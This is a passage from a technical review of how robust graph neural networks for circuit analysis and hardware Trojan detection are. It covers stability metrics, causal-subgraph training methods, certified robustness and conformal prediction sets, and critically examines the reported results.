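after subtracting each column's mean. Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 1 when the gates keep the same arrangement relative to each other, and lower when the arrangement changes.

CircuitGate had the highest CKA under all four transformations, averaging 0.834. Under one transformation, a plain GCN scored 0.651 and the original DeepGate 0.428. The researchers also measured how well each network predicted the functional similarity of pairs of gates in the transformed circuits. The table gives averages over the four transformations.

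| Network | CKA (higher is more stable) | Error in functional similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.673 | 0.373 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.712 | 0.245 |
| DeepGate | 0.475 | 0.232 |
| DeepGate3 | 0.722 | 0.194 |
| DeepGate4 | 0.691 | 0.236 |
| CircuitGate | 0.834 | 0.140 |

Functional supervision alone evidently did not make the vectors stable, since DeepGate3 was only slightly more stable than GraphSAGE despite having much richer supervision than DeepGate. Stable vectors did not necessarily represent function well either. The GCN's vectors changed less than DeepGate's but were much worse at predicting functional similarity. A network could score well on CKA by giving nearly every gate a vector based on crude, stable properties, and still be useless for classification. Networks that ignore a citation graph's edges are over-robust in a similar way.

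DeepGate's low score may be due more to how it was trained for this comparison than to functional supervision. The comparison used circuits from ForgeEDA, a large public collection, on which *CircuitGate* reports an average error in signal probability of 0.160 for DeepGate, 0.141 for DeepGate2 and 0.042 for a GCN. But Li and colleagues had found DeepGate far better than a GCN at this task, and Zheng and colleagues, also using ForgeEDA circuits, measured an error of 0.028 for DeepGate2 and 0.152 for a GCN. The *CircuitGate* comparison trained every network on only 5% of the collection, which may have suited some of them better than others.

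A classifier's labels can also change when CKA is high. Suppose two gates have the one-number vectors 1 and −1, and a rewrite swaps them. CKA is still 1, because the gates are as far apart as before. But a classifier that labels positive numbers "adder" and negative ones "comparator" would now get both gates wrong. The measure also leaves out gates that have no counterpart in the other version, which are the most likely to be unfamiliar. The four transformations were standard ones, chosen without regard to the damage they do, so the test represents ordinary synthesis, not the guided searches of AttackGNN and NetDeTox.

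### Why no efficient representation can be perfect

An ideal representation would give two circuits the same vector if and only if they compute the same function. Complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any efficient network can do this for all circuits. The argument uses three classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check, and coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such proofs.

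1. Equivalence is in coNP, because a single input on which two circuits differ proves that they are not equivalent.
2. Any logical formula can be written as a circuit F of about the same size. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when F outputs 0 for every input, which means that F is equivalent to a circuit Z that always outputs 0.
3. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. Deciding equivalence must therefore be coNP-complete too.
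4. If a network could compute ideal vectors in polynomial time, comparing the vectors of F and Z would decide whether the formula is satisfiable, also in polynomial time. P would then equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

The networks described here all run in polynomial time, so the argument applies to them. More training data or a better loss would not help, because the limit is on what the trained network can compute.

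However, this limit applies to the worst case. It does not prevent a network from handling adders, or most of the circuits that engineers build. It also does not rule out a representation that always gives equivalent circuits the same vector, but sometimes gives circuits with different functions the same vector too. For example, one could simulate every circuit on the same 1,000 inputs and use the list of outputs as its vector. Rewriting a circuit without changing its function would then never change a classifier's answer. However, the method requires knowing which input of one circuit corresponds to which input of the other, and a thief could hide this by renaming and reordering the inputs.

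### Converting circuits to a standard form

One could convert every circuit to a standard form first, so that the network doesn't have to learn to ignore differences in structure. DeepGate does part of this by converting circuits to and-inverter graphs. When Li and colleagues trained DeepGate on circuits with their original gate types, its average error on one set of benchmarks was 0.044, compared with 0.029 when they converted the circuits first.

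Converting a circuit to AND gates and inverters completely undoes some rewrites. For example, De Morgan's law rewrites NOT (a AND b) as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). Conversion replaces the OR gate with an AND gate that has an inverter on each input and on its output, which gives NOT ((NOT NOT a) AND (NOT NOT b)). Removing the double inversions restores NOT (a AND b), so a classifier that converts its input this way would receive the same graph for both versions.

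The swap between XOR and XNOR can survive, though. A common conversion of a XOR b is

NOT ( NOT (a AND NOT b) AND NOT (NOT a AND b) ).

If the circuit instead contains an XNOR gate with an inverter on input a, the same conversion rules give

NOT (NOT a AND NOT b) AND NOT (a AND b).

Both expressions have three AND gates and compute the same function, but their graphs are different, so a function can have more than one and-inverter graph. *CircuitGate* tests stability only by changing one and-inverter graph into another, and these changes considerably altered every network's vectors.

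A form that is unique for each function is called canonical. The best-known example for circuits is the reduced ordered binary decision diagram. It takes the inputs in a fixed order, branches on whether each is 0 or 1, and merges branches that lead to the same results. Two circuits with the same function and the same input order always produce the same diagram, so a classifier that read these diagrams would not be affected by rewriting.

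The diagrams can become far too large. Consider the function (a₁ AND b₁) OR (a₂ AND b₂) OR … OR (aₙ AND bₙ). If the diagram tests each aᵢ immediately before its bᵢ, it needs only 2n + 2 nodes. If it tests all the a inputs first, it has to distinguish all 2ⁿ combinations of their values and needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes. For n = 20, the two orders give 42 nodes and about two million. For multiplication, no order avoids exponential growth, which matters here because multipliers are among the circuits that GNN-RE has to recognise.

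Unless P equals NP, no canonical form can always be computed in polynomial time, because comparing two converted circuits would then decide equivalence in polynomial time. Canonical forms can still be useful for small pieces of a circuit, where exponential growth does no harm. But a rewrite can move the boundaries between pieces, as it did with the cuts in Zhao and Shamsi's experiment.

### Trojans that almost never act

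Even a good representation of function may miss a hardware Trojan. Suppose a Trojan changes a circuit's output only when 32 of the input bits have one particular combination of values. The truth tables of the clean and infected circuits then differ in one of every 2³² entries, or about 4.3 billion. The chance that any of 100,000 random inputs triggers the Trojan is about 1 in 43,000. A network trained on simulated outputs would almost always get the same training values for both circuits, so its training would not push it to separate them.

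A trigger that fires more often could also go unnoticed. The trigger described by Hasegawa and colleagues fires once in 256 inputs, so it changes the signal probability of an output by at most 0.004. DeepGate's average error is about five times that.

Pan, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, avoid this problem by telling the network which differences matter. They rewrite a clean circuit with De Morgan's law to produce a matched example, and insert a Trojan into it to produce an unmatched one. If z is the clean circuit's vector, z⁺ that of a matched example and z⁻ that of an infected copy, two parts of the loss are

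‖z − z⁺‖² and max(0, m − ‖z − z⁻‖²).

The first part pulls matched circuits together. The second pushes the infected copy away until its squared distance from the original is at least m. The third gathers all clean circuits around one centre and all infected circuits around another. This third part requires labels showing which circuits are infected, so the training is not fully self-supervised, though the paper describes it as self-supervised.

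SAND averaged 98.1% accuracy across the benchmarks, compared with 92.2% for the next best detector. On benchmarks absent from training, the figures were 94.2% and 75.4%. The 98.1% may be somewhat high, because SAND averaged 95.5% in a separate test of 20 trials.

It is unclear how much the De Morgan rewrites contributed, because Pan and colleagues did not train a version without them or test SAND on rewritten Trojans. The training also rewards similar structure, since the other matched examples include pieces cut out of a circuit, which do not have the same function as the whole. Pan and colleagues also appear to rewrite only clean circuits. If so, the network is never trained to recognise a rewritten Trojan as a Trojan.

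An infected copy computes almost the same function as the original, so SAND's encoder can separate them most easily by recognising the structure of the inserted gates. A rewrite can change that structure. Training the encoder to separate them therefore solves the problem of rare triggers but may make it depend on structure again.

A detector could withstand rewriting better if it examined the function of individual wires. A trigger that fires once in 4.3 billion inputs has to produce its signal on some wire, and that wire carries the same value almost all the time, however the gates before it are arranged. But legitimate circuits contain such wires too, such as the output of a 32-bit equality comparator, so a detector that flagged all of them would raise many false alarms.

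## Does separating causal from spurious subgraphs help?

Some training methods aim to stop the network from relying on shortcuts. They split each graph into a part that determines the label and a remainder that is only correlated with the label, then train the network to predict from the first part. Researchers developed these methods for molecules, images converted to graphs and synthetic graphs, so the evidence for them does not come from hardware.

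### Discovering Invariant Rationales

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, presented a method called DIR. It relies on the idea that the causal part of a graph should predict the label equally well whatever the rest of the graph looks like. Nobody has to tell the network which part is causal. Training repeats four steps:

1. A GNN computes a vector zᵢ for each node and gives the edge between nodes i and j the score σ(zᵢ · zⱼ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring edges form the candidate causal part c, and the other edges form the remainder s.
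2. The program pairs each candidate part with remainders from other graphs. Each pair keeps the label of the graph that supplied c.
3. A second GNN computes a vector for c and one for s. One classifier scores the classes from c and another scores them from s. Multiplying the first set of scores by σ of the second gives a joint prediction.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce

𝔼ₛ[R(s)] + λ Varₛ[R(s)]

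Here R(s) is the average loss when remainder s accompanies the candidate parts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on variation. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.5 with each of two remainders, while another has losses of 0.1 and 0.7. The second has a lower average, 0.4, but its variance is 0.09. With λ = 2, its total is 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the first, so training would select the first network.

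Exchanging remainders should make little difference to the joint prediction if c is the true causal part, but changes it if c is the shortcut, because the remainder then contains the real cause. DIR trains the remainder classifier separately to predict the label, which is meant to absorb the shortcut. At test time, DIR uses only the prediction from c.

### The spurious-motif benchmark

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on 18,000 synthetic graphs, each made of a motif attached to a larger base. The motif (a cycle, a "house" or a "crane") determines the label, and the base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. In training, each motif appears on one particular base with probability b and on each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. In the test set, motifs and bases are paired at random. The table gives test accuracy, and guessing would score 33.3%.

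| Training method | No correlation | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| DIR without the variance penalty | 45.9% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 37.1% |
| DIR | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

With the spurious correlation in the training data set to b = 0.9, ordinary training was no better than guessing, and DIR was 6.3 points more accurate. But DIR was also 4.0 points more accurate when the training data had no such correlation. Raising b from no correlation to 0.9 lowered accuracy by 9.4 points with ordinary training and 7.2 with DIR, so DIR prevented only about two points of that loss.

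Accuracy was low even without a correlation, probably because the test graphs averaged 89 nodes, compared with 25 in training. At b = 0.9, only about one of DIR's five highest-ranked edges belonged to the motif on average, although the competing methods did worse.

Wu and colleagues also helped every method by using accuracy on a validation set without the spurious correlation to decide when to stop training. Such a set may not be available in practice. For circuits, the equivalent would be labelled netlists from the unfamiliar synthesis flow.

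### Causal attention

Sui and colleagues designed causal attention to approximate the sum over shortcuts in their causal diagram. It divides each node and edge between a causal part and a shortcut part, using weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, instead of assigning each edge entirely to one part. Training rewards correct predictions from the causal part and pushes predictions from the shortcut part towards equal probabilities for all classes. It also adds the causal vector of one graph to the shortcut vector of another and trains the model to predict the first graph's label from the sum.

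One test of separating causal from spurious subgraphs used 8,000 synthetic graphs in four classes. When the correlation between class and base was strongest, 90% of "house" graphs in training had a tree as their base, compared with 10% of graphs in the other classes.

| Network | No correlation, ordinary | No correlation, causal attention | 90% correlation, ordinary | 90% correlation, causal attention |
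|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 90.9% | 95.1% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| GIN | 96.7% | 96.9% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| GAT | 92.7% | 96.7% | 87.6% | 92.6% |

The GIN results are the best evidence that causal attention counteracts shortcuts. Causal attention improved GIN by only 0.2 points when the data had no spurious correlation, but by 5.6 points when it had one. For GAT, a network that weights neighbours by learned attention, it added 4.0 points without the correlation and 4.9 with it, so most of the benefit was unrelated to the shortcut.

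When an ordinary GCN misclassified a graph with a tree base, it mostly predicted "house", the class that usually had tree bases in training. When it misclassified a graph with the other kind of base, it mostly predicted one of the other three classes. The errors followed the shortcut from base to class, whereas errors caused only by unfamiliar inputs would be expected to spread across the classes.

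On eight real datasets, causal attention improved accuracy for all 24 combinations of dataset and network, but 21 of the gains were below 1.5 percentage points. On the smaller datasets, accuracy varied by several points between rounds of cross-validation, so each gain is weak evidence on its own, though their consistency is some evidence of a small benefit.

### Letting an annotator correct the network

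DIR and causal attention have to work out for themselves which part is causal. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, have an expert mark the nodes that should matter. Their method, XIGL, adds this penalty to the usual loss:

λ Σⱼ (1 − eⱼ) sⱼ² / Σⱼ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in the features of node j, and eⱼ is 1 if the expert marks the node as relevant and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of the network's sensitivity that falls on irrelevant nodes. Dividing by the total sensitivity stops the network from reducing the penalty by becoming insensitive to every node.

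One test used 1,000 random graphs in two classes, each defined by a motif. The training graphs also contained a node whose colour revealed the class, but the test graphs did not. The other test used images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, with coloured patches that matched the digit in training but were random in testing. The table shows accuracy with and without corrections for every training graph.

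| Network | Coloured nodes, no corrections | Coloured nodes, corrections | Digits, no corrections | Digits, corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4% | 71.2% | 26.3% | 30.6% |
| GIN | 52.9% | 74.2% | 0.2% | 33.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8% | 70.5% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| GAT | 50.9% | 74.3% | 22.6% | 25.3% |

The 0.2% for GIN is probably a misprint for 20%, since guessing among ten digits would score about 10%. Corrections raised accuracy on the coloured graphs by 11 to 23 points, but the standard deviations across the five runs were 18 to 21 points. The shortcut was also exaggerated, because the feature for the revealing colour had a value of 100, while those for other colours had a value of 1.

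Annotating every graph would take a lot of work, so Younesian and colleagues also tried correcting fewer than a fifth of them. In one strategy, they chose the graphs where the network's sensitivity was most concentrated on a few nodes, on the theory that a network learns shortcuts quickly and confidently. On the digits, this beat random selection by 1.7 to 2.4 points for three of the four networks, but was five points worse for GIN. On the coloured graphs, it beat random selection only for the GCN.

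The experiments took the corrections from the known construction of the graphs, so they did not test how well people can supply them. The method also requires explanations that reflect what the network uses. Whitten and colleagues found that two explanation methods often disagreed about the same Trojan detector, so an engineer might correct an error in the explanation rather than in the detector.

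### Causal disentanglement when neighbours differ

In heterophilic graphs, linked nodes tend to have different labels. For example, telephone scammers mostly call legitimate customers. *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that recurring patterns mislead GNNs on such graphs, and proposes a network, CD-GNN, to prevent this.

CD-GNN uses learned masks to split each node's neighbourhood and trains one GNN on shortcuts and another on causes. The loss for the first emphasises examples that it already finds easy. Each example's weight in the second network's loss is

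W = Lₛ / (Lₛ + L_c)

where Lₛ and L_c are the two networks' losses on that example. If the shortcut network does badly, with a loss of 2, and the causal network has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If the shortcut network's loss is only 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.17. The causal network therefore learns mostly from examples on which the shortcut fails. CD-GNN also shuffles shortcut vectors between examples and penalises statistical dependence between the two sets of vectors.

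CD-GNN had the highest accuracy on six of seven datasets. It scored 59.0% on Squirrel, where the best of the ten other methods scored 50.2%. On Roman-empire, its lead was only 0.6 points. On Questions, it scored 97.20%, while five other methods scored 97.18% with no variation between runs, which suggests that those five gave every node the same label.

These results do not show that CD-GNN removed shortcuts, because the training and test nodes came from the same graphs and had the same correlations. The evidence that recurring patterns cause the errors is also weak. In one experiment, a GCN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 54.5% as the researchers relabelled nodes to raise the share of edges between differently labelled nodes from 9.8% to 50%. The relabelling may have left the graph without enough information to predict the new labels.

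### Comparisons with ordinary training

Methods often look better in the papers that introduce them. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for graph learning under distribution shift, includes a motif-and-base dataset similar to DIR's own and a dataset of sentences converted to graphs. DIR was less accurate than ordinary training in all 12 results on these two datasets, by 0.4 to 18.6 points.

*Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern. DIR beat ordinary training in only two of 11 tests, one on motifs and one on drug molecules. Many of the differences were within the variation between runs, and the paper proposes its own method, so its experimenters had less reason to tune DIR carefully. Some other methods did better, including GIL, which tries to infer the conditions under which each graph arose and beat ordinary training in four of the five tests on the GOOD datasets.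 The benefit of separating causal from spurious subgraphs evidently depends on the dataset and the implementation, so DIR's poor results do not discredit the whole approach.

### When the causal part cannot be identified

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) proved that no method can reliably find the causal part without further assumptions, so better tuning cannot solve every case. In their example, every graph consists of a causal piece and a spurious piece. The causal piece indicates the wrong label with probability α, which is the same in every environment (the conditions under which the data were collected). The spurious piece does so with probability β, which varies between environments.

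Suppose α is 0.2 and the data come equally from two environments, with β = 0.1 in one and β = 0.3 in the other. Once the data are mixed, the causal and spurious pieces are each wrong 20% of the time. The mixed data would be the same if the two pieces switched roles, so any algorithm that picks the right piece before the switch must pick the wrong one after it. Knowing which environment each graph came from would solve this, because only the causal piece has the same error rate in both.

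Recombining parts, as DIR does, can reinforce a mistake in separating them. Suppose α = 0.25, β averages 0.15, and the method has identified the spurious piece as causal and the causal piece as spurious. It then keeps each spurious piece with its label and attaches a random causal piece. In the new graphs, the spurious piece still matches the label 85% of the time, but the causal piece matches it only half of the time. Training on these graphs would increase the model's reliance on the spurious piece.

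Chen and colleagues show that identifying the causal subgraph becomes possible under two assumptions. First, the relationship between each spurious subgraph and the label must differ between at least two training environments. Second, the same kind of subgraph, causal or spurious, must be the better predictor in every environment. Their method, GALA, trains an ordinary network and then looks for what correctly and incorrectly classified graphs of the same class have in common. They report improvements of up to 30%, but GALA works only if the first network has learned the shortcut.

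If all the netlists come from one synthesis flow, the first assumption fails when a motif typical of that flow predicts the label equally well across the whole set. Recombining the training circuits cannot show that another tool would omit the motif. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of DIR, which may fail on spurious patterns that its stored remainders do not contain.

### A rewritten adder has no spurious part

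A more basic difficulty for circuits is that these methods assume the cause and the shortcut occupy different parts of the graph. Wu and colleagues describe graphs that violate this assumption. Each contains several copies of one motif, which determines the label, and the copies of one type of motif are usually connected in a ring. The ring is only a shortcut, but it consists of the motifs themselves, so removing it can also remove part of the cause. They leave such graphs outside the scope of DIR.

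The small adder circuit from the earlier example, (a XOR b) AND c, has the same problem. Its rewrite consists of an inverter, an XNOR gate and an AND gate. If a method discards the inverter as an accident of synthesis, the remaining gates form the graph of the comparator circuit, (a XNOR b) AND c. The two versions of the adder share only the AND gate, which the comparator also has, so no selection of gates can capture the adder's function independently of how the circuit is built.

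If every gate matters, the correct causal part for DIR is the whole circuit. This leaves no remainder to exchange, so DIR reduces to ordinary training. The same happens with XIGL, because an annotator would have to mark every gate as relevant, which would make every eⱼ equal to 1 and the penalty zero.

Recombination could also introduce wrong labels. If DIR splits an adder in two and pairs one half with part of a comparator, the result keeps the label "adder" but may not perform addition. Contrastive learning on equivalent circuits avoids this because it rewrites the whole circuit without changing its function.

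### Where separation could still help

XIGL is better suited to detecting Trojans in whole designs. If most encryption circuits in a training set are infected and most serial ports are clean, a detector could do well by recognising encryption circuits. The Trojan and the surrounding design are largely separate sets of gates, so exchanging the surroundings could weaken this shortcut. XIGL would also be easy to apply, because benchmarks for gate-level detection already record which gates belong to the Trojan.

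Balanced training data might achieve the same thing more simply. Sreekumar and colleagues included every training design both with and without Trojans, in the same proportions, so recognising a design did not help predict the label. Their single GNN still missed every Trojan in the test, so it must have had other weaknesses. Separating the Trojan from its surroundings would not solve the rewriting problem either, because a rewrite can change the gates inside the Trojan.

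Separating causal from spurious subgraphs could also help networks that label gates by module. If the multipliers in the training designs always feed adders, a network could use nearby multiplier gates as evidence that a gate belongs to an adder. Because the neighbouring module is a separate subgraph, it could be swapped for another during training to discourage the network from relying on it.

Motifs planted by a backdoor attack are also separate subgraphs, but these methods would probably keep them. Such a motif determines the label in the poisoned training data, so a method that selects stable predictors would probably classify it as causal.

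The papers on DIR, causal attention, XIGL and CD-GNN include no experiments on circuits, so all of these are predictions.

Unlike researchers who work with molecules, circuit researchers can create environments at will, by synthesising the same source code with several tools and libraries. The origin of each netlist is then known, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an older method, can use this information without dividing the graph. It learns vectors for which the same final classifier works best in every environment.

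The evidence for IRM on other graphs is mixed. It beat ordinary training in all five tests on the GOOD datasets in *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, but in only two of the 12 results from *GOOD* in which DIR lost. DIR outperformed IRM in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but they gave IRM randomly chosen groups of graphs instead of real environments, so it lacked the information it needs.

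## Can the network be made to abstain, or be given a guarantee?

The defences so far are meant to make a network answer correctly more often. More conservative methods give fewer confident answers in order to make fewer confident errors. A certificate proves that a prediction cannot change under any perturbation within a stated limit, so a user can rely on certified predictions and be wary of the rest. Abstention lets a model return several possible labels, or none, and leaves the decision to an engineer.

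### Randomised smoothing

Many certificates for GNNs use randomised smoothing. Write φ(G) for a randomly perturbed copy of a graph G and f for any trained classifier. The smoothed classifier g takes a majority vote over many such copies:

g(G) = the label y that maximises P( f(φ(G)) = y )

As *EvA* (2025) explains, g changes slowly as its input changes, whatever classifier f is. For images, φ adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If the top label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, the vote cannot change while the image stays within a distance

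R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.25, a vote of 90% to 10% gives R = 0.32, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives R = 0.58.

For graphs, φ adds or deletes edges. Suppose it deletes each edge with probability p, and label A gets a share P_A of the votes on G. An attacker removes r edges to make G′. With probability pʳ, the noise deletes those same r edges from G, and the result then has the same distribution as a noisy copy of G′. Even if all the other copies of G vote for A, the share for A among copies of G′ is at least

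( P_A − (1 − pʳ) ) / pʳ.

This exceeds ½ when P_A > 1 − pʳ/2. For p = 0.8, label A needs more than 60% of the votes to withstand one deletion, 74.4% to withstand three and 99.4% to withstand 20.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, tried to reduce the loss of accuracy that such heavy noise causes. Before each vote, their method repairs the noisy graph by linking papers with similar words and unlinking dissimilar ones. It also discards votes in which the GNN had low confidence, and they prove that the guarantee still holds when it does so. The table shows results for Cora-ML with 10,000 noisy copies. The guaranteed figures count only papers whose predicted topic is both correct and certified.

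| Method | Deletion noise, original graph | Guaranteed against 20 deletions | Addition noise, original graph | Guaranteed against 20 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 78.1% | 48.8% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| AuditVotes | 81.1% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 71.3% |

The addition noise links each unconnected pair of papers with probability 0.2, which adds nearly 800,000 false edges to a graph with 7,981 real ones. Ordinary smoothing then has an accuracy of 14.0%, no better than guessing among seven topics. Its accuracy doesn't fall under attack, probably because it gives every paper the same topic. The 409% improvement that Lai and colleagues highlight is relative to this 14.0%.

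The repair step would be hard to apply to circuits because connected gates need not resemble each other, whereas papers that cite each other tend to share vocabulary. Deleting 80% of an adder's wires also leaves a circuit that no longer adds, so the votes could depend only on the local patterns that survived.

### Counting the changes in a rewrite

Replacing an XOR gate with an XNOR gate and an inverter on one input makes four kinds of change to the graph:

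| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Edge removed (from the input signal to the old gate) | 1 |
| Edges added (from the input signal to the inverter, and from the inverter to the new gate) | 2 |
| Node inserted (the inverter) | 1 |
| Gate type changed (XOR to XNOR) | 1 |

One certificate that Lai and colleagues tested covers any seven edge changes, but only if no new nodes appear. These rewrites add nodes, so the certificate doesn't cover even one of them, although seven edge changes would otherwise be enough for two.

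*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes this restriction. It divides a graph into subgraphs, classifies each one separately and takes a vote. In the simplest version, each edge belongs to exactly one subgraph, so changing an edge can alter only one vote. If the vote is 12 to 3, four changed edges can reduce it to 8 to 7 but cannot reverse it. A second version puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph, so an inserted node can alter only one vote, however many connections it has. The guarantee holds with certainty because the method uses no random sampling.

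Li and Wang report that about 60% of whole graphs keep a correct, certified label when an attacker makes ten changes of any kind. In the second version, the XNOR rewrite counts as at least three changes because it inserts an inverter, changes a gate's type and removes a wire, so ten changes allow at most three rewrites. For single nodes, they report about 70% at 200 changes, which would allow at most 66 rewrites. However, if a gate's features count the gate types around it, as GNN-RE's do, each rewrite also changes the features of nearby gates and uses up the limit faster. Even without this effect, rewriting a tenth of the gates, the lightest level in Zhao and Shamsi's experiment, would take about 300 changes in a 1,000-gate circuit.

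The method also uses node identifiers to assign edges to subgraphs. This makes sense for accounts in a social network, but gate names in a netlist are arbitrary, and synthesis may replace all of them. Renaming the gates could therefore change which edges are in every subgraph, even if the wiring stays the same.

A limit high enough to cover rewrites can also cover changes of function, because a change of function can take fewer changes to the graph than a rewrite. Suppose a certificate for the adder circuit (a XOR b) AND c covers the rewrite that replaces XOR with XNOR and an inverter. It must also cover the smaller change that replaces XOR with XNOR alone. That change produces the comparator circuit (a XNOR b) AND c, so the network would have to give the adder and the comparator the same label.

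A useful certificate for circuits would cover every equivalent circuit within a budget and no others. Gohil and colleagues note that existing certificates address ordinary changes to nodes and edges, and they leave certificates for rewrites like theirs to future work. No such certificate seems to exist yet. *CircuitGate* measures stability but does not guarantee it.

In principle, one could apply smoothing to rewrites by letting φ(C) be a random rewrite of circuit C and taking a majority vote over the labels the network gives to such rewrites. For a functionally equivalent circuit C′, let d be the largest difference, over all sets of circuits, between the probabilities that φ(C) and φ(C′) fall in the set. A label's vote share can then differ by at most d between C and C′, so a label with vote share P_A on C keeps its majority on C′ if P_A − d > ½. But if C and C′ are adders with very different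 carry logic, a few random rewrites of each will probably never produce the same graph. In that case d = 1, and the bound gives no guarantee.

Cleaning up such graphs first, for example with the two rewriting algorithms in *Efficient NPN Classification for Large Functions using Graph Neural Network*, could make them more similar but would not make them all identical.

### Limiting the network's sensitivity

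Another kind of guarantee limits how quickly a network's output can change. A network f has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. The margin m is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. If the input moves by a distance ε, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 L ε, so the label cannot change while √2 L ε < m. With m = 3, this allows a distance of 2.1 if L = 1 but only 0.7 if L = 3.

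Training can encourage a small L and a large m. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A margin penalty such as max(0, κ − m) raises the loss whenever the correct class leads by less than κ.

The guarantee also depends on computing L correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier certification programs could wrongly declare predictions safe. One cause is power iteration, a method that approaches the largest singular value from below. If it stops early, it underestimates L, and the guarantee is stronger than it should be. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier and formally verified the program itself.

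Distances between feature vectors are no better than edge counts at distinguishing a rewrite from a change of function. In the earlier example with two-step gate counts, the adder circuit has the vector (1, 0, 0), its XNOR rewrite has (0, 1, 1) and the comparator has (0, 1, 0). The comparator is closer to the adder (√2 ≈ 1.41) than the rewrite is (√3 ≈ 1.73), even though the rewrite computes the same function as the adder. Limiting sensitivity would work better with features that reflect function, since equivalent circuits would then lie closer together.

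### Probing circuit networks with queries

A customer who rents a classifier usually cannot inspect its weights. Karn and colleagues therefore estimate its fragility by submitting circuits and recording how the output responds. Their framework has six measures:

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | How strongly the output responds to small changes in the features |
| Local Lipschitz constant | How steep the response is near a given input |
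| Hessian curvature | How quickly that response itself changes |
| Prediction margin | The gap between the top two class scores |
| Robustness radius | The smallest change that alters the prediction |
| Noise stability | How much the output varies under random noise |

They applied the framework to networks trained on two standard collections of circuits, ISCAS'85 and EPFL, into which they had inserted three types of Trojan. They then altered the features to cause errors. Their GCN's accuracy at labelling single gates as Trojan or clean fell from 100% to 16%. It fell from 99% to 90% for small groups of gates, and from 93% to 64% for whole circuits. Accuracy at predicting gate types fell from 92% to 69%.

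Each change to a single gate could move a feature vector by a distance of up to 5. Swapping one gate type for another moves it by only about 1.4, if the features record types as 0s and 1s. The whole-circuit test used only 14 circuits, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points.

If the measures are useful, they should identify the networks that fail most often. The table compares the Jacobian norm with the share of predictions that changed. HW2VEC is a graph-learning tool from the group that developed GNN4TJ.

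| Task | Network | Jacobian norm | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate type | GCN | 5.7 | 30.7% |
| Gate type | GAT | 8.4 | 38.5% |
| Gate type | GraphSAGE | 12.1 | 39.6% |
| Gate type | GIN | 21.5 | 47.3% |
| Gate type | GraphSAINT | 30.6 | 35.7% |
| Trojan gates | GCN | 1.5 | 84% |
| Trojan gates | HW2VEC | 1.5 | 46.5% |
| Trojan gates | TrojanSAINT | 4.0 | 72% |
| Trojan circuits | GCN | 0.0001 | 28.6% |
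| Trojan circuits | HW2VEC | 0.0001 | 78.6% |
| Trojan circuits | TrojanSAINT | 0.0001 | 92.9% |

For gate types, the Jacobian norm ranks four of the five networks correctly by failure rate, but GraphSAINT has the highest norm and the second-lowest failure rate. For Trojans, two networks with almost the same norm can have very different failure rates. The prediction margin is no better a guide on Trojan gates, where TrojanSAINT has by far the largest margin but is less stable than HW2VEC.

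The robustness radius is wrong in some cases. It averaged 20 for all three Trojan-gate detectors, although changes of 5 or less altered 46.5% to 84% of their predictions. The figure of 20 may be the upper limit of the search.

Karn and colleagues recommend defences that limit sensitivity or increase margins, but do not test them. They also leave analysing AttackGNN's rewritten circuits to future work, so it is unknown whether any of the six measures predicts failure on equivalent circuits.

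### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction makes no claim about perturbations. It turns the output of any classifier into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, for example 95% of the time. It requires a calibration set of labelled circuits that the classifier has not trained on, and a score for how unusual a circuit looks as a member of a class. For a new circuit x and a class k,

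p_k(x) = (number of calibration circuits in class k at least as unusual as x) / (number of calibration circuits in class k)

The usual version adds 1 to both counts to allow for x itself. The prediction set contains every class for which p_k(x) > α. If x comes from the same source as the calibration circuits of its true class, it is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the chance that it falls among the most unusual 5% is about 5%. Hence

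P( correct label is in the set ) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier produces large sets. A set containing both "clean" and "infected" is always correct, but it doesn't help the engineer decide which label applies.

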